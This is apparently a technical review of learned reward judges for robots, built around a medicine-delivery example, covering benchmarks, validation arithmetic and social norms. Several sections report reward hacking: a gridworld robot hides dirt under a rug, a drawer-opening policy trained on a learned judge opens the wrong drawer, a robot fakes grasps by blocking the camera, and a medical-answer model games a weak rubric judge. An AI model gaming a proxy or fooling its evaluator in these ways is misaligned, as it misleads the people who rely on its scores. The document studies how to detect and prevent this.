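*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 judges and judging methods by the question their output answers. Suppose the medicine robot drops its box two metres from the patient's door.

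- **Is the task done?** The answer is no.
- **How far along is it?** The score should fall when the box does.
- **Which run is better?** The judge may prefer this run to one in which the robot never left the shop, although both have failed so far.
- **What return can we still expect?** If this robot usually picks up dropped boxes, the value may hardly change. For a robot that can't pick them up, it should fall sharply.

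Some judges can be used to answer several of these questions. Robometer, for example, returns a progress score for each image, a probability of success, and a preference between two runs, but RoboReward returns a single grade from 1 to 5 for a whole run.

### How developers train judges

Some judges need no training on robot data. TOPReward, for example, scores a video by the probability that an existing vision-language model assigns to the answer "true" when given the video and asked whether the task is complete.

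Other developers train the judge on successful demonstrations and use elapsed time as the label, so the image halfway through a ten-minute delivery counts as 50% progress. These labels take almost no effort to produce. But they train the judge to give later images higher scores, and successful demonstrations contain few examples of later images that deserve lower ones.

The judge therefore also needs examples of failure, which are scarce in most collections of robot recordings. Developers often make them from successes by playing a video backwards, cutting it short or pairing it with the wrong instruction. A judge trained on reversed videos may still miss a dropped box, because a real drop doesn't look like a delivery in reverse. RoboReward's training data combine altered demonstrations with real runs that people scored. Robometer's training data contain more than a million recordings from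 21 robot platforms, including failed and mediocre runs.

People can also train a judge by comparing short clips. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way. A person repeatedly chose the better of two clips, a model learned the reward function that best explained these choices, and the robot trained on that reward. The system showed the person the pairs where the model was most uncertain. The robot needed about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, while it collected about 70 hours of simulated experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

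Judges trained on comparisons commonly use the same formula as the RoboArena ranking. That formula depends only on differences between scores, so such a judge can rank runs but can't show whether any of them is good enough.

### Cost and credibility

Wan and colleagues compare about 150 ways of judging robots on two criteria, availability and credibility. A method has high availability when its verdicts take few resources to produce and come often and early in the run. Its credibility is how much a high score reveals about the task.

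| Source of the judgement | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| People | Low, because each verdict takes time | Closest to what people want, though sometimes inconsistent |
| Written rules and formal proofs | High once the necessary measurements exist | Very high if the rule and its assumptions fit the task |
| Learned judges | High | Depends on how well the judge handles new data |
| The policy's own signals | Highest | Indirect, because they describe the policy and not the outcome |

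They conclude that credibility falls as availability rises, and that there is therefore no free checker.

Written rules are an exception, at least once they are in place. A temperature logger in the medicine box, with a rule that rejects any trip above the limit, would cost little per delivery and be more credible about temperature than a person watching a video. Wan and colleagues note that rules and proofs give the strongest guarantees of the methods they survey. But someone has to buy the logger and think of the rule, and the rule covers only temperature. If the initial expense and effort count, the exception is smaller.

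Credibility also varies within each group. A star rating and a pharmacist's test are both human judgements, but only the pharmacist can detect spoiled medicine. Among learned judges, those with special training are not reliably more accurate. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, a general-purpose model called Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. All five judges built to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

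One of those five was the larger version of RoboReward, which scored 0.62. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that the same judge had the best overall accuracy of 22 models on its developers' own benchmark. The two tests differ, since the judge gives a grade in one and a yes or no in the other. Even so, a pharmacy that relied on the developers' result could have chosen the wrong judge for its robot.

Wan and colleagues' claim therefore describes a tendency with exceptions. Their survey compares published methods rather than testing all four kinds of judgement on the same robots, so it can't show how strong the tendency is.

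### RRM-Bench-1K

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, to find out what learned judges respond to. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of real robots carrying out 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies in a closed loop, so their failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that can fall as well as rise.

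Four groups of videos separate success from things that usually accompany it.

| Test | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes a watering motion but the plant gets no water | A lower score than for a watered plant |
| Wrong object or destination | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | A lower score than for the right basket |
| Result later lost | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | A falling score |
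| Hidden view | The camera shows the front of a drawer but not what the robot puts inside | No verdict, or a very uncertain one |

The 27 judges included 19 specialised ones, seven general-purpose vision-language models and a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers. The first analysis used only their final scores. In 28 tasks, some runs were more complete than others. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete run in 85% of these tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. TOPReward did so in only 38%. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.1 Sol is roughly 67% to 96%, so it is clearly better than chance, but this test can't show that it is better than the judges that reached 82% and 75%.

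Picking the best run is easier than recognising that a run has failed. The benchmark includes 33 runs from 11 tasks in which the robot achieved nothing. Liang and colleagues counted how many of these scored at least as high as the median fully completed run of the same task. The share was 15% for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Robometer, and 76% for LRM-8B, a judge whose score hardly ever changes. Because 15% is only five runs, its confidence interval is wide, about 5% to 32%. The differences among the best judges may be due to chance, but the gap between them and LRM-8B is too large for that.

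### Judges often miss lost progress

The second analysis compared the judges' scores from one second to the next. The reference score changed 17,381 times, and only 1,702 of those changes were falls. A judge that always predicted a rise would be right 90% of the time, so the judges need to be tested on the falls.

The table below compares the two abilities for five judges. The first column of figures shows how many runs in the top-scoring tenth were fully complete.

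| Judge | Complete runs in top tenth | Share of real falls predicted | Share of predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 93% | 4% | 21% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| ProcVLM | 45% | 47% | 13% |
| Random | 47% | – | 10% |

RoboReward is an excellent filter for finished runs but predicts almost none of the falls, partly because its five grades are too coarse to reflect small changes. Flora-Rewarder predicts almost half of the falls, but most of its predicted falls are false alarms.

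The results also depend on which images the engineer includes in each request, so an error rate measured with one type of request does not apply to another. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's results when one request contained all the images of a run. When each request contained only two neighbouring images, the model predicted 36% of the falls instead of 24%, but only 33% of its predicted falls were real, down from 74%.

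Some causes of falls are much harder to detect than others. With whole sequences, the general-purpose models predicted 12% to 39% of the falls that followed a drop or a failed release, but at most 6% of those that followed a placement at the wrong destination. In the wrong-basket example, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full completion. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge compares the destination with the instruction. A judge scoring the medicine robot would have the same problem if the robot delivered a box to the neighbour's door.

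The judges did better when a finished result was later undone. Robometer predicted 55% of these cases, and one version of another judge, Robo-Dopamine, predicted 68%. But there were only 66 cases, all in seven runs, so these percentages could change a lot with more data.

A common quality measure, the correlation between a judge's scores and elapsed time in successful runs, hides this weakness. A clock that never receives the video gets a perfect 1.00, while RoboReward gets 0.81, so a pharmacy that chose between them by this measure would pick the clock.

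### What the camera doesn't show

People make mistakes too when the view is poor. In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, people watched video clips of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object, and their approval became its reward. The robot learned to earn approval by placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

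Without depth cues, the images may be the same whether or not the hand holds the object. A better judge therefore helps only if the images contain evidence that the current judge misses.

Contact is often hard to see even from a reasonable angle. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges were reliable when an object's movement revealed the outcome, but no judge's balanced accuracy exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact. Judges tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome raised the best judge's accuracy by about two percentage points.

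More than a third of the videos in RRM-Bench-1K show only some or none of the necessary evidence. Poorer views made 24 of 26 judges less accurate at predicting rises and falls. In the drawer example, the robot put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave this successful run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not show the placement. Treating the 0.04 as a measurement would repeat the mistake of replacing an unobserved reward with zero.

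None of the judges, as tested, could report that the view was insufficient. For the general-purpose models, this was partly because the instructions for pairs of images required an answer of +1 or −1, even when the evidence was ambiguous. On 22 videos without any evidence of the task, six of the seven models predicted progress for 55% to 99% of the changes. When they scored whole sequences and could repeat the same score, they sensibly kept it almost constant. Liang and colleagues did not test whether these models would decline to judge if the instructions allowed it.

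Extra cameras can supply the missing evidence. With three synchronised views instead of one, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on pairs of images increased from 0.64 to 0.73 (out of 1, averaged over rises and falls). A majority vote over its verdicts on the three separate views was less accurate, so the model was combining information across views. Five specialised judges with separate inputs for each camera also improved, and they did better with a poor main view and two others than with a good view alone.

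But adding cameras did not improve Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in one image. Some of the judges' predictions also changed when engineers swapped the main camera with another, so any report of a judge's accuracy should include the camera arrangement.

### How to validate a judge

To validate a judge, engineers compare its verdicts with a trusted reference, such as the pharmacist's tests. A single agreement rate is not enough, because accepting a failure and rejecting a success have different effects. Let a be the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, and b the share of failed runs that it accepts, which is its false-positive rate. If a policy's true success rate is s, the judge accepts a share of

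a·s + b(1 − s) = b + (a − b)s

Suppose the judge marks 95% of successful runs (a) and 20% of failed runs (b) as successes. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time then appears to succeed 57.5% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 87.5% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30 because the judge multiplies it by a − b, here 0.75. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 multiplies the gap by only 0.54, so telling two policies apart would take about 1/0.54², or 3.4, times as many runs as with a perfect judge.

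If a and b are the same for every policy, the judge still ranks the policies correctly, and engineers can solve the equation for s. But these rates can depend on how a policy fails. Suppose robot A delivers 85% of its boxes and drops the rest, while robot B delivers 80% and takes the rest to the wrong door. If the judge accepts 95% of successes, 10% of drops and 70% of wrong deliveries, it gives A a success rate of 82% and B a success rate of 90%, which reverses their order.

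Engineers should therefore measure both error rates on the kind of run the judge will score. The judge in *GE-Sim 2.0* did worse on generated videos than on real ones, and changing the robot, camera or policy can have a similar effect.

It is hard to collect enough failures to test the judge when the policy rarely fails. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's false-positive rate is below 5%, we need about 60 failed runs, and the judge must reject them all. A robot that succeeds on 98% of its trips needs about 3,000 trips to produce 60 failures. Failures from an older, worse robot are easier to collect, but they may also be easier to recognise.

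The reference that a judge is checked against can also be wrong, and Wan and colleagues find that few papers report how often. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time and a human rater 95%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of runs, so the judge looks less accurate than it is. If a poor camera angle misleads both of them, they agree on the wrong answer and the judge looks more accurate than it is. Having a second person rate the same video measures how consistent people are, but exposing an error they share takes better evidence, such as video from another camera or opening a box to see what is inside.

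Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their benchmark by hand and replaced attempts whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. They took the remaining labels from the original sources without checking them, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

### Which errors each use tolerates

A judge that scores every run too high can still be used to choose the best of several runs or policies, provided it does not favour one policy's failures over another's.

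When engineers use a judge to select training data, the two types of error have different consequences. Suppose half of 1,000 runs succeeded. The judge with a = 95% and b = 20% keeps 475 successes and 100 failures, so 17% of the selected runs are failures. With a stricter threshold, it might keep 60% of the successes (300) and 5% of the failures (25), which lowers the share of failures to 8%. If recordings are plentiful, this reduction may be worth losing 175 more successful runs.

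Wan and colleagues set a higher standard for judges that supply a training reward or decide during a run whether the robot may act. In those uses, a judge's error in a rare situation can matter far more than its average accuracy, because the policy may favor actions that lead to that situation.

Approving a robot is also demanding, because it depends on the level of the robot's success rate. With the same judge, a robot that just meets the pharmacy's 98% standard appears to succeed on 93.5% of trips, while an unfit robot with a true rate of 97% appears to succeed on 92.75%. An error of one percentage point in the estimate of a would shift the result by more than that difference.

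The pharmacy can correct the judge by having the pharmacist check a random sample of boxes, as SureSim corrects a simulator with real trials. If the robot succeeds half the time, this judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.76 with the true outcomes, so the judge could replace up to 58% of the pharmacist's checks. At a success rate of 98%, the correlation falls to 0.43, and the judge could replace at most 18% of the checks. If all the failures were spoiled medicines that look normal on camera, the correlation would be close to zero, and the pharmacist would have to open as many boxes as without the judge.

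## What happens to a proxy once policies are trained or selected on it?

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated robot on a 5 × 5 floor with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy is a cheap sensor's count of the cells without visible dirt, up to a maximum of 24. The true reward is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

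Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that hides dirt scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while the other, which does not hide dirt, scored 23.9 and 3.6. A neural network trained on the proxy then learned to hide dirt. Its final policy reached a sensor reading of 23 and delivered nothing. Random exploration discovers how to hide dirt under the rug much sooner than how to deliver it to the bin, because covering a piece takes a single action and delivering it takes a long sequence.

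To correct this, Osei subtracted 2 from the training reward whenever the robot covered dirt or ended a run with undelivered dirt on board, and added demonstrations of honest cleaning. The retrained policy never used the rug and delivered two pieces, with the same sensor reading of 23. This penalty works because of an exact equation. Every piece that vanishes from the sensor's reading has gone to the bin, under the rug or into the robot, so

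rise in sensor reading = pieces delivered + penalised events

Anyone who can count the penalised events can therefore calculate the true reward by subtraction, which is impossible when the true reward is really hidden. The equation also shows that the correction was incomplete. The sensor reading rose by three, but only two pieces reached the bin because the robot was still carrying the third when the run ended.

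### When a proxy is hackable

Reward hacking means optimising a flawed proxy and getting poor results on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise condition for when this can happen. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

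If there is no such pair, a change that raises the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward.

In one example, a household robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The kitchen can then offset a difference of at most one counted room, so a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true value.

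This proxy becomes hackable once policies can be random. Suppose policy A always cleans only the attic, so its proxy score and true reward are both 1. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, so its proxy score is 0.9 and its true reward is 1.9. The proxy ranks A above B, although B earns nearly twice the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set contains all random policies, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them rates all policies equally.

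Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, so the label can't be used to predict what training will do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Training on the proxy counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. To apply this definition, someone still has to decide how much each kind of failure matters, because training can make both successes and harmful failures more common.

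### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this combination in a simulated robot arm trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. An attempt succeeds if that drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 mm further out.

In five training runs, the reward was the probability of success that Robometer assigned at the end of each attempt. Robometer is a learned judge that is good at recognising finished tasks. In the other five, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. All ten runs started from the same policy, trained on demonstrations, and lasted 5,040 attempts. The researchers tested the starting policy and the ten trained ones on the same 512 random seeds. They also ran the starting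 policy and three policies from each group on a real robot, with 120 trials per row of the table.

| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the true signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. Wrong-drawer failures rose more for each of the five Robometer policies than for any of the five trained on the true signal. If the choice of reward made no difference, a separation this clean in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of 252 possible groupings, or 0.8%. On the real robot, the gap in wrong-drawer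 failures was 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 25.

The success rate also counts attempts that open both drawers. When Luo and colleagues added three more training runs per reward, about half of the Robometer policies' extra successes opened both drawers. Training on a second judge, RoboReward, had much the same effect as training on Robometer, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

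Whether the Robometer policies are better than the starting policy depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success has a reward of 1 and a wrong-drawer failure has a reward of −w, training changed the average true reward by 0.102 − 0.109w, which is negative if w is above 0.94. For a robot that fetches medicines from a cabinet, w could be far higher, and the training would then count as reward hacking under the narrower definition too.

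### Why both usual checks passed

Before using a judge for training, engineers usually check whether it separates successes from failures. During training, they check whether the success rate rises. Robometer passed both checks.

A standard measure for the first check is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, but when successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

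The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were others, mostly attempts that achieved little. Robometer separated the successes from these other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so the overall figure is

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

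Robometer detects that the robot has opened a drawer but hardly distinguishes between drawers. When the researchers rescored the recordings with an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one.

### How training changes the share of each outcome

The second check passed because training turned low-scoring failures into both successes and wrong-drawer failures. A short derivation explains why. Many training methods try to raise the average score without moving too far from the starting policy. Let p₀(τ) be the probability of attempt τ under the starting policy, p(τ) its probability under the new policy, and r(τ) its score. The new policy maximises

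Σ p(τ) r(τ) − b Σ p(τ) ln(p(τ)/p₀(τ))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. The number b sets how much weight this divergence gets.

Now define another distribution, q(τ) = p₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/b)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(τ) = b ln(q(τ)/p₀(τ)) + b ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, p₀ cancels and leaves

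b ln Z − b Σ p(τ) ln(p(τ)/q(τ))

The first term is constant and the remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and q, so the objective is highest when p equals q. Optimal training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(score/b) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all attempts with the same outcome have the same score, the share of that outcome changes by the same rule.

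For the drawer task, the starting shares are 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-drawer failures and 68.7% other failures. Suppose their scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which are close to Robometer's averages, and b is 0.4. Then

success: 0.172 × e^1.5 = 0.771

wrong drawer: 0.141 × e^1.5 = 0.632

other failure: 0.687 × e^0.5 = 1.133

Dividing each by their sum, 2.536, gives new shares of about 30%, 25% and 45%. Successes and wrong-drawer failures grow by the same factor because they have the same score. Training can therefore make wrong-drawer failures more common even when the judge scores them no higher than successes. Under gentle optimisation (a large b), any outcome whose average score is above the overall average becomes more common, and here the overall average is only 0.33.

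Stronger optimisation can reverse the gain in success. Suppose wrong-drawer failures score 0.7 instead of 0.6. With b = 0.4, success still rises to 28%. With b = 0.05, wrong-drawer failures, the highest-scoring outcome, reach 86% and success falls to 14%. Luo and colleagues observed such a reversal in separate experiments, in which the policy's network stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 noise inputs to it. In one training run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4.

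The rule is exact only if training just reweights the attempts that the starting policy already makes, but ordinary training also creates new behaviour. Reweighting the recorded attempts by their actual Robometer scores, with b chosen to match the rise in average score during training, predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures. The measured increases over all eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the rule predicted the direction of both changes correctly but underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

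The change in the mix of failures also invalidates error rates measured before training. On related drawer attempts, Robometer's success probability exceeded 0.6 for 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 2% of other failures. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of all failures before training and 34% afterwards. If the 89% and 2% rates stay the same, Robometer's overall false-positive rate nearly doubles, from about 17% to 32%, so a correction based on the earlier rate would overestimate the trained policy's success.

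### Predicting the harm before training

Engineers can apply the rule before training because it uses only the starting policy's attempts. They run the policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes and score every attempt with the judge. If a harmful outcome scores higher on average than the alternative outcomes, training will probably make it more common.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a second simulated task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose between the cubes mostly by position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks if a decoy of almost the same red started in that position, but not if the two cubes swapped places.

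Both predictions were correct. With the decoy in the second position, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, they fell from 18% to zero. A third arrangement had the correct cube in the first position and sometimes used a blue decoy, which Robometer distinguished more easily. Decoy stacks again fell to zero, as predicted.

The check's predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's main comparisons, and the researchers made seven of them before training. But the comparisons cover only two tasks and two judges. The check also depends on knowing which outcomes compete. In the third arrangement, applying the rule separately to each decoy colour would have wrongly predicted the result for the red decoy, because the policy used one choice of position for both colours. People also have to recognise and label the harmful outcome. The check can't detect a failure that the starting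 policy never produces or that nobody thinks to look for, such as medicine spoiling inside a closed box.

### Removing credit for the wrong object

If the check predicts harm, optimising more gently only delays it. Changing the instruction doesn't help much either. When the researchers subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", the difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

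Their solution was a program that, after each simulated attempt, resets every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to the same judge. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new images show that drawer in its original position. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still scored 0.61.

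Training on these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the true signal. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

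A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. Successful attempts usually nudged another drawer too, and the number of successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts.

The reset requires a simulator that records the position of every object, so engineers can't use it to train directly on a real robot. It also removes evidence of damage. If the robot opens the right drawer but knocks over a glass on the way, the new images show the glass standing. The reset would not help with a medicine robot that takes the right box to the wrong door, because the instruction names the box and the program would leave it at that door.

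### Judges kept out of training

Engineers can look for reward hacking by keeping some judges out of training. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last versions of a policy with the judge used for training and with a panel of other judges, then calculating

panel gain / proxy gain

Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the panel's rises from 0.48 to 0.57. The ratio of the panel's gain to the judge's is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3, so the panel confirms less than a third of the apparent improvement. A negative ratio means the panel rates the policy lower than before. If the judge's gain is small, random errors can change the ratio a lot, so engineers should report both gains alongside it. They can also track the panel's rejection rate on runs that the training judge accepted.

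The best example so far comes from language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a weak judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger judges, which played no part in training, checked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. This share rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. When they trained with a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

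A panel cannot expose an error that its members share. In the same study, judges with the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The list rewarded complete answers, but the trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their panel as a stronger reference than the training judge, but not as the truth.

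Using RoboReward in the drawer experiment would lead to the same problem as with the panel. RoboReward gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, compared with 0.79 over all attempts. If its average score for each outcome stayed the same, policies trained on Robometer would score about 0.84 and those trained on the true signal 0.83. RoboReward would therefore confirm the apparent improvement and rank the Robometer-trained policies slightly higher, even though they are worse.

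The ratio of the gain in true success to the gain in proxy score doesn't reveal harmful failures, even if success is judged perfectly. Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 and the true success rate rose by 0.102, giving a ratio of 0.74, which looks healthy. The panel therefore has to report harmful failures separately.

### Picking the best of many policies

Selection can also inflate a proxy score, even without training. Suppose the pharmacy has 20 candidate policies that all deliver usable medicine on exactly 90% of trips, and it tests each on 50 trips. Each policy's observed success rate is correct on average, but the highest of the 20 averages 97%. The chance that at least one policy reaches the pharmacy's 98% standard is about 50%, compared with 3% for a single policy.

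Statisticians call this the winner's curse. One common definition of its size is the gap between the chosen option's estimated and true averages (*Valuing Winners*, 2026). In this example, the gap is 7 points.

When the policies really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true success rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, as 50 trips would. If both are roughly normally distributed, the real part of a policy's lead over the average is expected to be

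3²/(3² + 4.2²) = 0.34

A policy that scores 96% therefore probably has a true success rate of about 92%. The pharmacy should still prefer this policy to the others, but it should not use the 96% to judge whether the policy meets the pharmacy's standard.

Wan and colleagues note that a judge's errors average out when engineers use it to rank policies that were not trained on its scores. This holds for the scores as a group, but the highest score is more likely than the others to include a large error in the policy's favour.

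If the errors are due to chance, testing the winner on new trips removes the inflation, provided the pharmacy accepts the result. If the winner fails and the pharmacy keeps testing candidates the same way until one passes, it is selecting again. With 20 policies that all fall just short of the standard, and a 5% chance of approving each by mistake, the chance of approving at least one is 64%.

Engineers who use recorded data both to choose a policy and to estimate its value need to keep the two uses separate. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends importance weighting on outcomes that the optimisation never used. Partial separation may not be enough. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested a common remedy that fits the outcome-prediction model on separate data but still evaluates the policy on the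 data used to choose it. On most of the datasets, this made the overestimate of the policy's value worse.

New data also can't remove errors that recur. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that estimates from a predictive model can remain biased even when the model that chooses the policy and the model that evaluates it are trained on separate data. Similarly, a judge that accepts deliveries to the wrong door will accept them again on new trips. If the pharmacy chose its robot by that judge's scores, it has to check the robot's deliveries some other way, for example by asking patients whether they received their medicine.

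## How can one judge whether the behaviour is appropriate?

An assessor needs a standard of conduct as well as a record of the run, because a policy can complete its task and still behave inappropriately. Suppose the medicine robot delivers the medicine intact and on time, but on the way it drives between two people who are talking. Or suppose an automated car passes a cyclist at a legal speed and distance, but frightens her so much that she stops cycling to work. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adapting its behaviour so that it does not make the experience worse for those around it. Both runs fail by that definition, although a judge that checks only for completion would accept them.

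### Law, safety, norms and preferences

Several kinds of standard apply to the same trip, and different people have the standing to set them.

| Kind | Example for the medicine robot | Who can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Keep out of the cycle lane | Legislatures, regulators and courts |
| Safety rule | Stop if anyone is within 30 cm of the bumper | Regulators, standards bodies and the company that answers for accidents |
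| Social norm | Don't pass between people who are talking | The people who share the pavement, through custom |
| Individual preference | Ring twice, because the patient is hard of hearing | The patient |

The patient can tell the robot not to ring, since that mainly affects her, but she can't allow it to drive faster past other people. The kinds also overlap, because a custom such as queueing may be a written rule in some places.

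Many norms depend on a person's role. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) represents a social situation as an "institution", made up of roles, actions, objects and the norms that connect them. In a restaurant, the customer may have to pay before the waiter serves the food. In football, the goalkeeper may handle the ball inside the penalty area. The same institution can apply to children in a meadow or to robots in a stadium, once someone decides who is the goalkeeper and which trees are the goalposts. An assessor therefore needs to know a robot's role before judging what it did. For example, Francis and colleagues suggest that a delivery robot should keep further away from people than a robot that guides them.

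### One conflict, three methods

Standards can conflict. Suppose two people are talking on a narrow pavement, one on each side, and the medicine robot has to get past. It has three options.

| Option | Seconds in cycle lane | Conversations interrupted | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive between them | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Use the cycle lane | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The pharmacy could give each violation a weight and add up the points for each option. With 0.5 points for each second in the cycle lane, 4 for an interruption and 1 for each minute of delay, interrupting scores 4, using the cycle lane scores 2 and waiting scores 3, so the robot should use the cycle lane. A weighted sum lets people trade small harms against each other, but it also means that a long enough delay can justify breaking the law. At 0.9 points per second, the cycle lane scores 3.6 and waiting becomes the best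 option. If the conversation then lasts one minute longer, waiting scores 4 and the cycle lane is the best option again.

A constraint rules out an option regardless of its benefits. If the pharmacy forbids both the cycle lane and interruptions, the robot has to wait, however late the medicine will be. If the pharmacy also forbids late deliveries, no option is allowed, and the constraints can't be used to determine which one is least bad.

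Ranked rules avoid this problem. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a run violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules, some ranked above others. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. No run is ruled out completely, so the robot always has a least bad option.

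The verdict depends on the method and, for ranked rules, on the ranking.

| Method | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Use the cycle lane |
| Cycle lane and interruptions forbidden | Wait |
| All three violations forbidden | No option allowed |
| Ranked: cycle lane, lateness, interruption | Drive between them |
| Ranked: cycle lane, interruption, lateness | Wait |
| Cycle lane ranked first, the others not ranked against each other | Drive between them or wait |

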